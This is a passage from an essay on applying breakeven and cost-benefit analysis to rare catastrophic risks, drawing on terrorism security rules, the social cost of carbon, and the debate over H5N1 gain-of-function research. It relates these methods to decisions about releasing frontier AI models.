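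To break even, the programme would have to prevent one bombing every 14 years, but the country had seen only one on that scale, sixteen years earlier. If such a bombing came every 16 years, the expected loss would be about $84 million a year, less than the programme's cost, so the programme would not break even if it stopped every one. At the $9.1 million per life that the department's airport security agency used five years later, it could break even, but only by stopping about four bombings in five. A single attack is very weak evidence of how often attacks happen, and the $1.35 billion loss estimate excludes most indirect losses. Even so, readers would have learned far more from a critical risk reduction than from the figure of 14.1 years.

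Congress had already ordered the department to regulate ammonium nitrate, and the department listed compliance with that law among the proposal's benefits. Even so, CISA, the department's infrastructure security agency, was still taking comments on a technical report about the proposal in 2019, according to its *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*.

The body scanner rule came even later in the decision. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began installing scanners at airports in 2008, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ordered it to invite public comment on them. Several people who responded to the 2013 proposal complained that it didn't quantify the benefits. One suggested a breakeven analysis, and the final rule, TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), included one.

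The scanners cost about $205 million a year. TSA imagined a passenger detonating a hidden bomb and killing everyone on board, and repeated the breakeven calculation for five aircraft.

| Aircraft destroyed | Loss | Scanners must prevent one attack every |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | $4.8 billion | 23.5 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2.8 billion | 13.6 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1.4 billion | 7.0 years |
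| Airbus A320 | $1.3 billion | 6.4 years |
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.1 billion | 5.3 years |

Deaths make up around nine-tenths of each loss, so the answer depends almost entirely on how many people are on board. Few flights from American airports used an A380, so the figures for the smaller aircraft, between five and seven years, are more relevant.

Nobody knew how often such bombings would happen without scanners. Critics pointed out that no attack from a US airport had succeeded since 2001, although the scanners did not arrive until 2008. TSA replied that the absence of attacks supported its case, because scanners deter attackers as well as catch them. The record is compatible with both views. TSA's main example was the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, but he boarded in Amsterdam, where TSA does not run the checkpoints.

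TSA was also inconsistent in how it treated effects it had not priced. It stressed that its figures omitted fear and damage to the wider economy, which would make the scanners look better if counted. Many commenters had objected to the loss of privacy, but TSA entered "N/A" for unquantified costs in its cost summary. The Mercatus Center's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment on the proposal, described the whole analysis as an attempt to justify a choice TSA had already made, which is hard to dispute given the dates.

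### Choosing the scenario, and attackers who switch

LaTourrette and Willis concede that breakeven analysis shows what a rule needs to achieve but not what it will achieve. Defenders of the method can reply that a target is still useful because officials can compare evidence with it. For example, inspectors could test a border check by sending people with forged papers and counting how many get through. This would measure how well the check works, but not how many terrorists would have tried to cross or what they would have done next.

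The choice of scenario is a more serious weakness, because the answer varies widely with it. LaTourrette and Willis showed this with their own border rule, using a slightly higher cost of $425 million a year. They compared that cost with the loss from a nuclear explosion, which averaged $42 billion across the 740 versions in RMS's model. With the average loss, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one explosion every 100 years. With the worst version, which costs $625 billion, preventing one in about 1,400 years would be enough. With the mildest, which costs $2 billion, the rule would have to prevent one roughly every five years.

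They think a single scenario is reasonable when a rule is aimed at one weapon or one kind of target. That is a fair defence of the fertiliser and scanner analyses, but it doesn't help with a border rule, which might prevent any of thousands of different attacks. An official who wants the rule can pick a large attack as its scenario.

Attackers can also respond to a security measure by choosing another target. James Hammitt, a Harvard economist who spoke at the 2011 workshop, distinguished attacks that a measure prevents from attacks that it diverts. Suppose scanners stop someone from destroying a Boeing 737-700, but that person bombs a railway station instead, causing $600 million of damage. The scanners have then saved only the difference between the two losses, about $475 million, and must divert one such attack every 2.3 years to cover their cost.

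When a commenter pointed out that terrorists could attack other targets instead, TSA answered that the existence of those targets did not prevent it from protecting air travel. TSA may be right about its legal duty, but the country still suffers the diverted attack, and TSA's breakeven figures don't account for that. Another commenter noted that an attacker could look for an airport without scanners. TSA, which had about 793 scanners at nearly 157 airports, replied that it had put them where it thought the risk was highest.

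Diversion can still have some benefit. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, counts the burdens that security places on terrorists as part of its benefit, including any reduction in their ability to do harm. A group that has to replace a reliable bomb with a poor one may kill fewer people. But Jackson warns that violent groups change their behaviour to rebuild what they have lost, so this benefit may shrink over time.

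The total-risk approach handles switching better. If a border rule stops some attacks and diverts others, only the net fall in risk counts towards the 7% to 13%. The official still has to judge how large that net fall will be.

### The same arithmetic turned against the spending

In 2011 Mueller and Stewart, a political scientist and an engineer, used breakeven analysis to argue that the United States was spending far too much on security. By 2009, federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on security than before 9/11. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had removed half of the original risk, and that the new spending had removed another 45%. Even with these assumptions, which they considered generous, they calculated that the extra spending would break even only if the country faced 1,667 attacks a year like the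 attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day.

These figures imply a loss of $100 million per attack. The breakeven number falls if the attack is larger. It is about 123 attacks a year using the department's $1.35 billion figure for Oklahoma City, and roughly one every four years using the worst nuclear explosion in RMS's model. Much of the headline figure comes from assuming a car bomb, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption, because a nuclear attack every four years is no more plausible.

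A better objection is that the spending might be why terrorism is rare. Mueller and Stewart reply that American deaths from terrorism would have to rise 35-fold, to about one 9/11 every year, before the risk approached levels that regulators usually call unacceptable. They add that the toll would have been much lower even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded. This is good evidence about the attacks that police stopped, but little evidence about attacks that nobody planned because security looked too strong.

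Their assumptions also produce a less lopsided result when combined with RMS's estimates. If security has removed 95% of the original risk, the new spending removed 45%, which is nine times the 5% that remains. If the remaining risk matches RMS's standard estimate, the new spending saves $24 billion to $47 billion a year, which is less than it costs, but not absurdly less. If the remaining risk is at the top of the range LaTourrette and Willis considered, the spending saves about $90 billion a year and pays for itself.

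RMS's estimate is probably too high. Mueller and Stewart use past attacks to estimate that an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about one in 3.5 million, or about 86 deaths a year nationwide. RMS expected 450 deaths a year among people at work alone. If the whole expected loss were lower in the same proportion, the border rule would have to remove about 70% of terrorism risk instead of 13%. The choice between these two respectable baselines therefore affects the result more than anything LaTourrette and Willis varied.

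The method can at least separate good measures from bad ones. Mueller and Stewart found that stronger cockpit doors might be worth their cost, air marshals were not, and body scanners were doubtful at best. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) argued in their comment on the scanner proposal, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, that TSA could easily publish such an analysis without revealing technical details or intelligence.

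### The 2011 workshop

Customs and Border Protection hoped the experts at the RAND workshop would help it move beyond breakeven analysis. The experts mostly advised it to keep the method and apply it better, because a full cost-benefit analysis was probably not feasible.

Baxter acknowledged that a breakeven figure does not show whether a rule is efficient and cannot rank alternatives that cost about the same. A figure based on one scenario also leaves out attacks that the rule would make less severe but not prevent. She thought the method was most useful in extreme cases, where a rule costs so much compared with what is at risk that its benefits are unlikely to justify it. She also thought it was useful for showing how much security benefit a rule must provide to break even after the agency has counted other gains, such as shorter queues.

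Department staff presented a more ambitious alternative. Their risk model contained about 50,000 chains of events, such as a group acquiring a weapon, entering by land and attacking a crowded building. Intelligence analysts estimated how likely the group was to choose each path, and programme staff estimated how likely each defence was to fail. The model could use these inputs to estimate how much risk a rule removed, with a range around the estimate. Since most of the inputs already existed, the staff thought the border rule would need at most 36 more hours of expert time.

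They also admitted that the people who know a programme best have an interest in saying that it works. Another participant warned against using experts to fill gaps in the data, because "if the experts don't know, your eliciting isn't going to help."

Some of the other suggestions were simpler. An agency could list the steps by which a rule is supposed to reduce attacks, and measure the early ones even if it could never measure the last. For example, better documents might lead to more matches with a watch list, and those to fewer improper entries. An agency could also introduce a rule in a few places first and compare them with the rest, provided the places were similar, since a trial at small ports would reveal little about large ones.

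### How far a model release resembles a security rule

A developer deciding whether to release a frontier model has the same shortage of past events to learn from. Much of its evidence is secret too, because publishing exactly how a model helps to make a pathogen would help people make one. And like the bomber who chooses a railway station, people blocked from misusing one company's model may go to a rival or download open weights, so restricting a model prevents only the risk it adds beyond those alternatives.

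The workshop's practical ideas also carry over quite well. A developer can test the early steps of a misuse scenario, for example by comparing how far novices get in a laboratory task with and without the model. Staged release resembles introducing a rule in a few places first, and has the same limitation if early users differ from later ones.

The loss is much harder to estimate for AI than for terrorism. The department could estimate the cost of a truck bomb because one had exploded in Oklahoma City, but no past AI catastrophe provides a comparable figure. RMS estimates that its worst nuclear attack would cost $625 billion, while ten million pandemic deaths, valued at $14.2 million each, would cost $142 trillion, more than 200 times as much. The breakeven probability falls in proportion, and experts may only be able to guess at probabilities that low. If the danger is an AI system that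 escapes control, experts also have no history of similar groups and weapons to draw on.

Another difference is that TSA could ask how much scanners would reduce an existing risk of terrorism, whereas releasing a model may create a new risk. The critical risk reduction is therefore useful mainly for judging safeguards or for a regulator that limits what many companies release.

A wrong breakeven figure would also have mattered less in the security cases. Congress had ordered the border and fertiliser rules, and the scanners were already in use, so none of these decisions really depended on the figure. A developer that released open weights because of a breakeven figure would be depending on it, and could not take the weights back the way TSA could remove a scanner.

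## Climate rules and the attempt to price an extreme harm

Climate change also threatens an extreme harm that nobody can estimate well, but in 2010 a group of US federal agencies set an official price for the damage that one extra metric ton of carbon dioxide does over the following centuries. Economists call this price the social cost of carbon.

With such a price, an agency can estimate whether a rule's benefits exceed its cost, not just calculate the breakeven figure. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and prevents 10 million tons of emissions. It breaks even if each ton does $50 of damage. At the 2010 price of $21 a ton, its benefits are less than half its cost, but at the 2023 price of $190 they are nearly four times its cost.

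### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a price

Economists calculate the price with integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate. They run a model once as it stands and once with extra carbon dioxide in a single year, then compare the results.

The model uses projections of population, economic growth and emissions to calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air and how much the world warms. The most important number at this stage is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave 3°C as its best estimate and 2°C to 4.5°C as the likely range.

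A damage function then converts warming into lost economic output. The 2008 version of DICE, a well-known model built by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, has this one, where *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius:

*share of output lost = 0.0024T² ÷ (1 + 0.0024T²)*

The loss is 1% at 2°C and 4% at 4°C. Finally, the economists convert the extra damage in each future year to a present value, add up the results and divide by the number of extra tons.

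The damage function is probably the weakest part of these models, especially at high temperatures. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, pointed out that it gives a loss of only 19% at 10°C. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, it would end up 44 times its present size instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9% a year. But he also cites research finding that, with warming of 11°C to 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill people after about six hours. Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures, as Weitzman acknowledges, but anyone who includes them in a model has to assume some level of damage.

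### Discounting

Much of the damage from a ton emitted today will come decades or centuries later, so the price depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future money. They do this partly because money invested today grows, and partly because future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them.

Over long periods, small differences in the discount rate have large effects on present value. Damage of $1 trillion in 200 years has a present value of $19 billion at 2%, $2.7 billion at 3% and $1.3 million at 7%.

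Many economists derive the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

*discount rate = impatience + (risk aversion × growth rate of consumption)*

Impatience is the extent to which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. Risk aversion measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If impatience is zero, risk aversion is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2 × 2% = 4%. But if a catastrophe made consumption shrink by 1% a year, the rate would be −2%, and a future dollar would be worth more than a present one. An analyst who applies 4% to every outcome is therefore assuming 2% growth even in outcomes where a catastrophe makes consumption shrink.

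Weitzman also argued that uncertainty about the discount rate gives the distant future more weight. Suppose 1% and 7% are equally likely to be right. For an amount 200 years away, averaging the two present values has the same effect as using a single rate of about 1.35%, far below the midpoint of 4%.

### The official price and its high-end value

The US government has changed its price several times. The first two rows below are for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars, and the later ones are for a ton emitted in 2020, in dollars of about the time. (The 2010 central value is about $23 in 2011 prices.)

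| Year | Central value | Range | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | $5 to $65 | First price for the whole government |
| 2013 | $33 | $11 to $90 | Newer versions of the same models |
| 2017 | None | $1 to $7 | Only damage inside the US, with rates of 3% and 7% |
| 2021 | $51 | $14 to $152 | Return to the earlier method |
| 2023 | $190 | $120 to $340 | New models and lower discount rates |
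| 2025 | None | None | White House order to stop using a price |

The 2010 working group published four values. Three were averages at different discount rates: $5 at 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. So the choice of rate alone changed the price by a factor of seven.

The fourth value, $65, was meant to represent the tail. The group ran each of three models 10,000 times on each of five scenarios, drawing a different climate sensitivity each time, and used a 3% discount rate. Five percent of the 150,000 results were above $65.

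This is a poor way to represent a catastrophe, because it shows where the worst 5% of results begin but not how bad they become. The group also ruled out any climate sensitivity above 10°C, and its models had mild damage functions like the one in DICE. The averages included the worst runs, but only as those models represented them. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of 5% or less. The EPA dropped the separate high-end value in 2023, and its three figures differed only in the discount rate.

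### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's main argument was that a better model might not solve the problem. He presented this argument in 2009 as the "dismal theorem", which combines a claim about probabilities with a claim about welfare.

The claim about probabilities is that extreme warming has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, it falls very quickly. Weitzman compared the two for climate sensitivity, choosing curves that both give a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

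| Climate sensitivity above | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

The curves are similar where scientists have evidence and differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C, where they have almost none.

Weitzman had a general reason to expect the fat tail. A bell curve's tail is thin when its average and spread are known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread might be much larger than the estimate. Allowing for that possibility turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

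The claim about welfare is that losses hurt more as people get poorer. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much as before to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1% of their original consumption.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version that shows how the two claims interact. Let *c* be the share of today's consumption that remains after a disaster, *a* a number that is smaller for fatter tails, and *η* risk aversion. For very bad disasters:

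*probability that consumption falls below c ≈ cᵃ*

*loss of welfare ≈ 1 ÷ c^(η − 1)*

Suppose each disaster in a series is ten times worse than the last, leaving 10% of consumption, then 1%, then 0.1%. If *a* is 3 and risk aversion is 2, the probability falls by a factor of 1,000 at each step and the loss grows by a factor of 10. Each step adds a hundredth as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total is finite. If *a* is 1 and risk aversion is 3, the probability falls by a factor of 10 while the loss grows by a factor of 100. Each step then adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total is infinite. The total is finite only if risk aversion is less than *a* + 1.

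The full theorem, in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), applies the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption. Doubling the size of a shock then squares the share of consumption that remains, so 10% becomes 1% and 1% becomes 0.01%. The probability of larger shocks falls too slowly to offset this, however much data the analyst has. Strictly, the quantity that becomes infinite is the present value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption. Taken literally, this means that people should give up nearly everything they have to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman did not recommend that, but concluded that cost-benefit analysis of climate change depends on assumptions about the extreme tail that no one can check.

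### How the answer depends on the cutoff

An analyst can always get a finite answer by cutting off the tail of the distribution, but that answer then depends heavily on where the cutoff is.

The MIT economist Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, used a simple model that makes this easy to see. Warming of *T* degrees divides consumption by 1 + *T*, risk aversion is 2, and both the thin-tailed and the fat-tailed distribution give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. Pindyck assumes that beyond some temperature an extra dollar stops becoming more valuable. His formulas give these averages for the value of an extra dollar, compared with its value in a world without warming:

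| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 13 | 13 |
| 20°C | 13 | 21 |
| 50°C | 13 | 39 |
| 100°C | 13 | 63 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

The cutoff hardly matters if the tail is thin. But if the tail is fat, raising the cutoff from 10°C to 100°C makes the answer almost five times as large, and no observation could show which cutoff is right.

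Weitzman put his own cutoff on the value of civilisation. Let *V* be that value per person, as a multiple of yearly consumption, and *q* the probability of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. With a risk aversion of 2, his equations imply:

*share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk = qV ÷ (1 + qV)*

The value of a statistical life is around 100 times yearly consumption, so 100 is a natural starting point for *V*. But civilisation may be worth more than the combined value of the lives of people alive today, because its end would also prevent every later generation. Weitzman calculated the answer for a 0.5% risk with *V* at 1,000, and the other rows use the same formula.

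| Value of civilisation per person | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 10 times yearly consumption | 5% |
| 100 times | 33% |
| 1,000 times | 83% |
| 10,000 times | 98% |

The probability is the same in every row, so scientists who agreed on it exactly could still disagree about whether to make a modest sacrifice or an overwhelming one.

### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition led to absurd results. For example, people would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

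Nordhaus also doubted that the climate tail is fat enough. Weitzman had averaged the upper estimates from 22 studies, and Nordhaus objected that this overstates the uncertainty, because combining independent studies should narrow the range. Using 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice, he argued that climate sensitivity is almost certainly below about 12°C. That limit would remove the infinite tail of temperatures, but it would reassure few people, given what 12°C of warming would do to human bodies. It also leaves open how much damage such warming would cause, as Weitzman had already pointed out in 2009.

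For evidence on damage, Nordhaus looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. They were surprisingly common, with output per person falling by at least 15% in about 11% of the ten-year periods he examined. But the worst were rare enough to suggest that *a* is about 3. The expected loss would then be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, the top of the range economists normally use.

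This evidence is weaker than it looks. For declines of more than 70%, Nordhaus estimated *a* at about 2.4, which lowers the threshold to 3.4. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia. A collapsing country can also get food, loans and refuge from its neighbours, help that would not be available in a global collapse.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for a regulator is that the theorem leaves out policy. A policy's value depends on how much it changes the tail, and the tail may be terrible whatever anyone does. If no available measure can stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on stopping smaller ones.

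Pindyck focused on the limit to what people would pay. An extra dollar is very valuable to someone close to starvation, but its value is still finite, and he suggested capping it at the value of a statistical life or some multiple of that. With such a cap, a fat tail no longer guarantees a higher result than a thin one. Raising the average warming in his thin-tailed example from 2°C to 3°C increases the result from 13 to 25, which is more than the fat-tailed result with a 20°C cutoff. An analyst who concentrates on the shape of the tail could therefore miss a more important change in the average.

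Income also limits what people can pay to prevent catastrophes. People who would give up 10% of their income to prevent any one of twelve catastrophes cannot pay to prevent all twelve, because that would take 120% of their income. An estimate of what it is worth paying to prevent one catastrophe is therefore too high if it ignores the others.

Weitzman answered that infinity is "a side show", because capping the value of a dollar removes the infinity but leaves the result dependent on the cap. He added that not knowing whether the tail is fat or thin is a reason to lean towards treating it as fat, much as a homeowner who gets conflicting advice about fire insurance shouldn't decide by tossing a coin.

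Both sides have a good case, partly because they address different questions. Nordhaus and Pindyck show that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending. Weitzman shows that a finite estimate can still be arbitrary, and their replies don't make the cutoff easier to choose. The estimates support his point. Pindyck's own *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2009), which used thin-tailed distributions, generally found that people should give up less than 2% of consumption to limit warming, compared with 83% in Weitzman's example. The two calculations address somewhat different questions, but a government could hardly act on both.

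### Pindyck's case for expert judgement

Pindyck later became one of the strongest critics of the models. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argued that their computer code makes the results look precise and scientific, although the results rest largely on the modeller's opinion. Modellers choose the discount rate and the damage function with little theory or data behind them, and can get almost any carbon price they want. He thought the models were least useful for catastrophic outcomes, which he considered the most important.

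He proposed asking for opinions openly. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he surveyed experts on how likely climate change was to reduce world output by 20% or more, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. Dividing the expected loss by the required cut gives an average price per ton. If the expected loss has a present value of $40 trillion and preventing it requires cutting emissions by 400 billion tons, the price is $100 per ton. This is also a breakeven figure, because it is the most that society should pay per ton, on average, to avoid the loss.

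The experts' answers implied a price of $200 or more, but they varied widely. When Pindyck removed outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers, the price fell to between $80 and $100.

Readers of a survey can at least see that they are getting opinions. But the experts have no more experience of 10°C of warming than the modellers do, and confidence is a doubtful reason for giving someone more weight. An expert can also give a probability of economic collapse that is inconsistent with their own views on warming, whereas in a model the two must be consistent. A sensible compromise would be to use models for the physical steps and openly stated judgement for the damage at high temperatures.

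### Is a poor number better than none?

The history of US climate rules offers some evidence on this question. Before the US had an official price for carbon emissions, agencies could easily treat the damage as zero. NHTSA put no value on lower carbon emissions when it set fuel economy standards for light trucks, and in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against it. The court accepted that the value was uncertain but held that it was "certainly not zero". The working group that produced the official price in 2010 began work in 2009.

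The price gave agencies a common figure for benefits they would otherwise have had to describe in words, but it didn't protect climate rules from a change of government. The first Trump administration cut it to between $1 and $7 by excluding damage abroad and using higher discount rates. It could cite existing guidance, Circular A-4, for both choices. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric* that the circular calls for discount rates of 3% and 7% and a focus on domestic effects. Critics could still identify each change and calculate its effect.

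The second Trump administration went further and told agencies to stop pricing climate damage unless a law required it. The White House expected such cases to be "few to none", as Argus Media reported in *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025). The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) quotes the president's complaint that the calculation has "a poor basis in empirical science". Pindyck had made a similar criticism of the damage functions, but he wanted a different estimate.

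The effect appeared within weeks. In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal carbon limits for power plants. Its analysis put a dollar value on the savings from the repeal, but Chemnick (2025), in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, reported that it put none on the resulting climate damage.

Even without a carbon price, critics can use other numbers. In February 2026 President Trump announced that repealing vehicle emission standards would save $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) compared this with the administration's own analyses, in which the estimated costs of the repeal ranged from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion.

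Regulation can begin without a price on the harm. US federal limits on greenhouse gases rested on a 2009 finding that the gases endanger human health, which created a legal duty to regulate them. The price affected how strict a rule could be and still pass a cost-benefit test. The Trump administration revoked the finding along with the vehicle standards, and Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*, expected several legal challenges.

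On this evidence, a poor estimate was better than none, mainly because agencies without one tended to act as if the damage were zero. Its effect is hard to separate from that of politics, though, because the governments that dropped or shrank the price also wanted weaker rules. A poor estimate is most useful when the decision is not close. Prices from $7 to $190 a ton don't settle whether to adopt the rule that breaks even at $50, but they are enough to approve one that breaks even at $2 and reject one that breaks even at $1,000.

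### What carries over to a model release

Weitzman's 2009 list of possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" a year later, but neither analysed these risks. Some of their argument still applies to frontier models.

The cutoff problem applies fully to model release, because a breakeven probability depends on the size of the loss. Suppose that withholding a model would cost 1% of a year's consumption. Weitzman's formula then gives a breakeven probability of about 1 in 10,000 if civilisation is worth 100 times yearly consumption per person, and about 1 in 100,000 if it is worth 1,000 times. A developer that reports only one of these figures makes a very large ethical judgement about the value of civilisation without disclosing it.

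Discounting matters much less if the danger is near. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% makes damage in 200 years count seven times as much, but damage in ten years only about 10% more. Extinction is an exception because most of the loss may consist of future lives, so the old argument about how much those lives count still applies.

Climate change and the release of open weights are both hard to reverse. If atmospheric carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, Weitzman's figures suggest that it would still be about 650 a century later, compared with 280 before industrialisation. He used this to argue against waiting to see how bad the warming gets before acting. The same reasoning favours delaying a model release, because the developer can still publish the weights later.

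The greatest difference between climate and AI risk is that AI has no counterpart to physical climate models. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in air bubbles up to 800,000 years old and calculate how much heat the gas traps. Even so, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) noted in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* that the likely range for climate sensitivity had stayed at 1.5°C to 4.5°C for more than 35 years. The IPCC narrowed it to between 2.5°C and 4°C in 2021.

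No equation of this kind connects an AI model's abilities to a probability of catastrophe. There isn't even a good unit to put a price on. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the danger from a model depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards work and what rivals have already released. Computing power is easy to measure, but two models trained with the same amount can pose very different dangers.

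An official "social cost of a model release" would rely on judgement at nearly every step, whereas the social cost of carbon relied on it mainly for damage and discounting. Pindyck's approach fits better because he asks experts directly how likely an extreme outcome is and what it would take to prevent it. But his climate experts disagreed widely even though they could draw on a century of physics, and AI experts would probably disagree much more.

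## Pandemic risk and the decision to pause dangerous research

Experts on dangerous pathogens have disagreed this widely too, and the US government had to decide what to do about their research while the disagreement continued. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spreads from person to person, but about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. The researchers wanted to know which mutations would let it spread, so that health officials could watch for them in birds and help prevent a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start one.

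Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, but some makes a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. A government that funds such work has much the same choice as a developer with a finished AI model. The work is useful but carries a small chance of global harm, and the government can let it proceed, restrict it or pause it.

### The 2014 pause

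In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took anthrax bacteria and a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 out of high-containment laboratories, wrongly believing that the material was safe to move. In October, after incidents like these, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. According to HHS, the US health department, the pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Officials asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Disease surveillance and vaccine programmes continued.

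The pause was meant to allow time for a risk assessment. According to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the government planned a one-year process. The process took just over three years.

### Two estimates of the same risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and showed how a risk assessment could work. American laboratories handling the most tightly regulated pathogens at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled spread. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the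 research.

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. If 1% to 60% of those infected died, a similar pandemic would kill roughly 17 million to 1.4 billion people. (The article prints 2 million as the lower figure, but its inputs give 17 million.) The expected toll is therefore about 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied in January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that these averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He used the same accident record but lowered the estimated risk at every step. The table shows each reduction and the objections that Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raised in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

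| Fouchier's step | Divides the risk by about | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none | 4 | A record with no cases still allows a rate of up to 0.15% a year |
| Count his ten staff, not an average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 | People with access differ greatly in how much time they spend inside |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
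| Vaccinate the staff | 3 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Give antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record already includes prompt treatment too |
| Vaccine and drugs make an infected worker less contagious | 100 | The factor is probably 5 to 8, even when all goes well |
| Quarantine exposed workers | 100 | Someone has to notice the exposure first |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets and spreads less well in people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to predict spread in people |

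Together these steps reduce the risk by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond a worker in his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. He did not estimate expected deaths, and he thought his opponents' figures for a pandemic were unrealistic. Even with those figures, his probabilities imply between 0.00004 and 0.04 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

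Most of the gap comes from assumptions about what happens after a worker is infected. Fouchier's last three steps divide the risk by 20,000, and no accident record supports a reduction that large.

Multiplying the steps also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but one mistake can defeat several of them. In Fouchier's calculation, quarantine and antiviral drugs after an exposure together divide the risk by 500. But if one infection in ten goes unnoticed, they can divide it by at most about ten. None of his laboratory's precautions would help if someone carried the virus to another building by mistake, as happened at the CDC.

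Lipsitch and Inglesby also argue that when an estimate is this low, the chance that the calculation is wrong matters more than the result. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that Fouchier is wrong and the true risk is one in 10,000 a year. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his highest estimate.

Their own estimate also has weaknesses, several of which they list. Laboratories that do this work usually have better containment than the average they used, and an altered virus might kill fewer than 1% of the people it infects or not spread between people at all. The high end of their range combines the worst value at every step. The low end is easier to defend, though it could still be too high for a very careful laboratory.

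### What the research would have to be worth

Neither side calculated a breakeven value, but multiplying each side's estimate of expected deaths by the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per life gives the benefit the research would need to offset those deaths.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths | Breakeven benefit per laboratory-year |
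|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 million | $20 trillion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | $28 billion |
| Fouchier, high | 1 in 33 billion | 0.04 | $600,000 |
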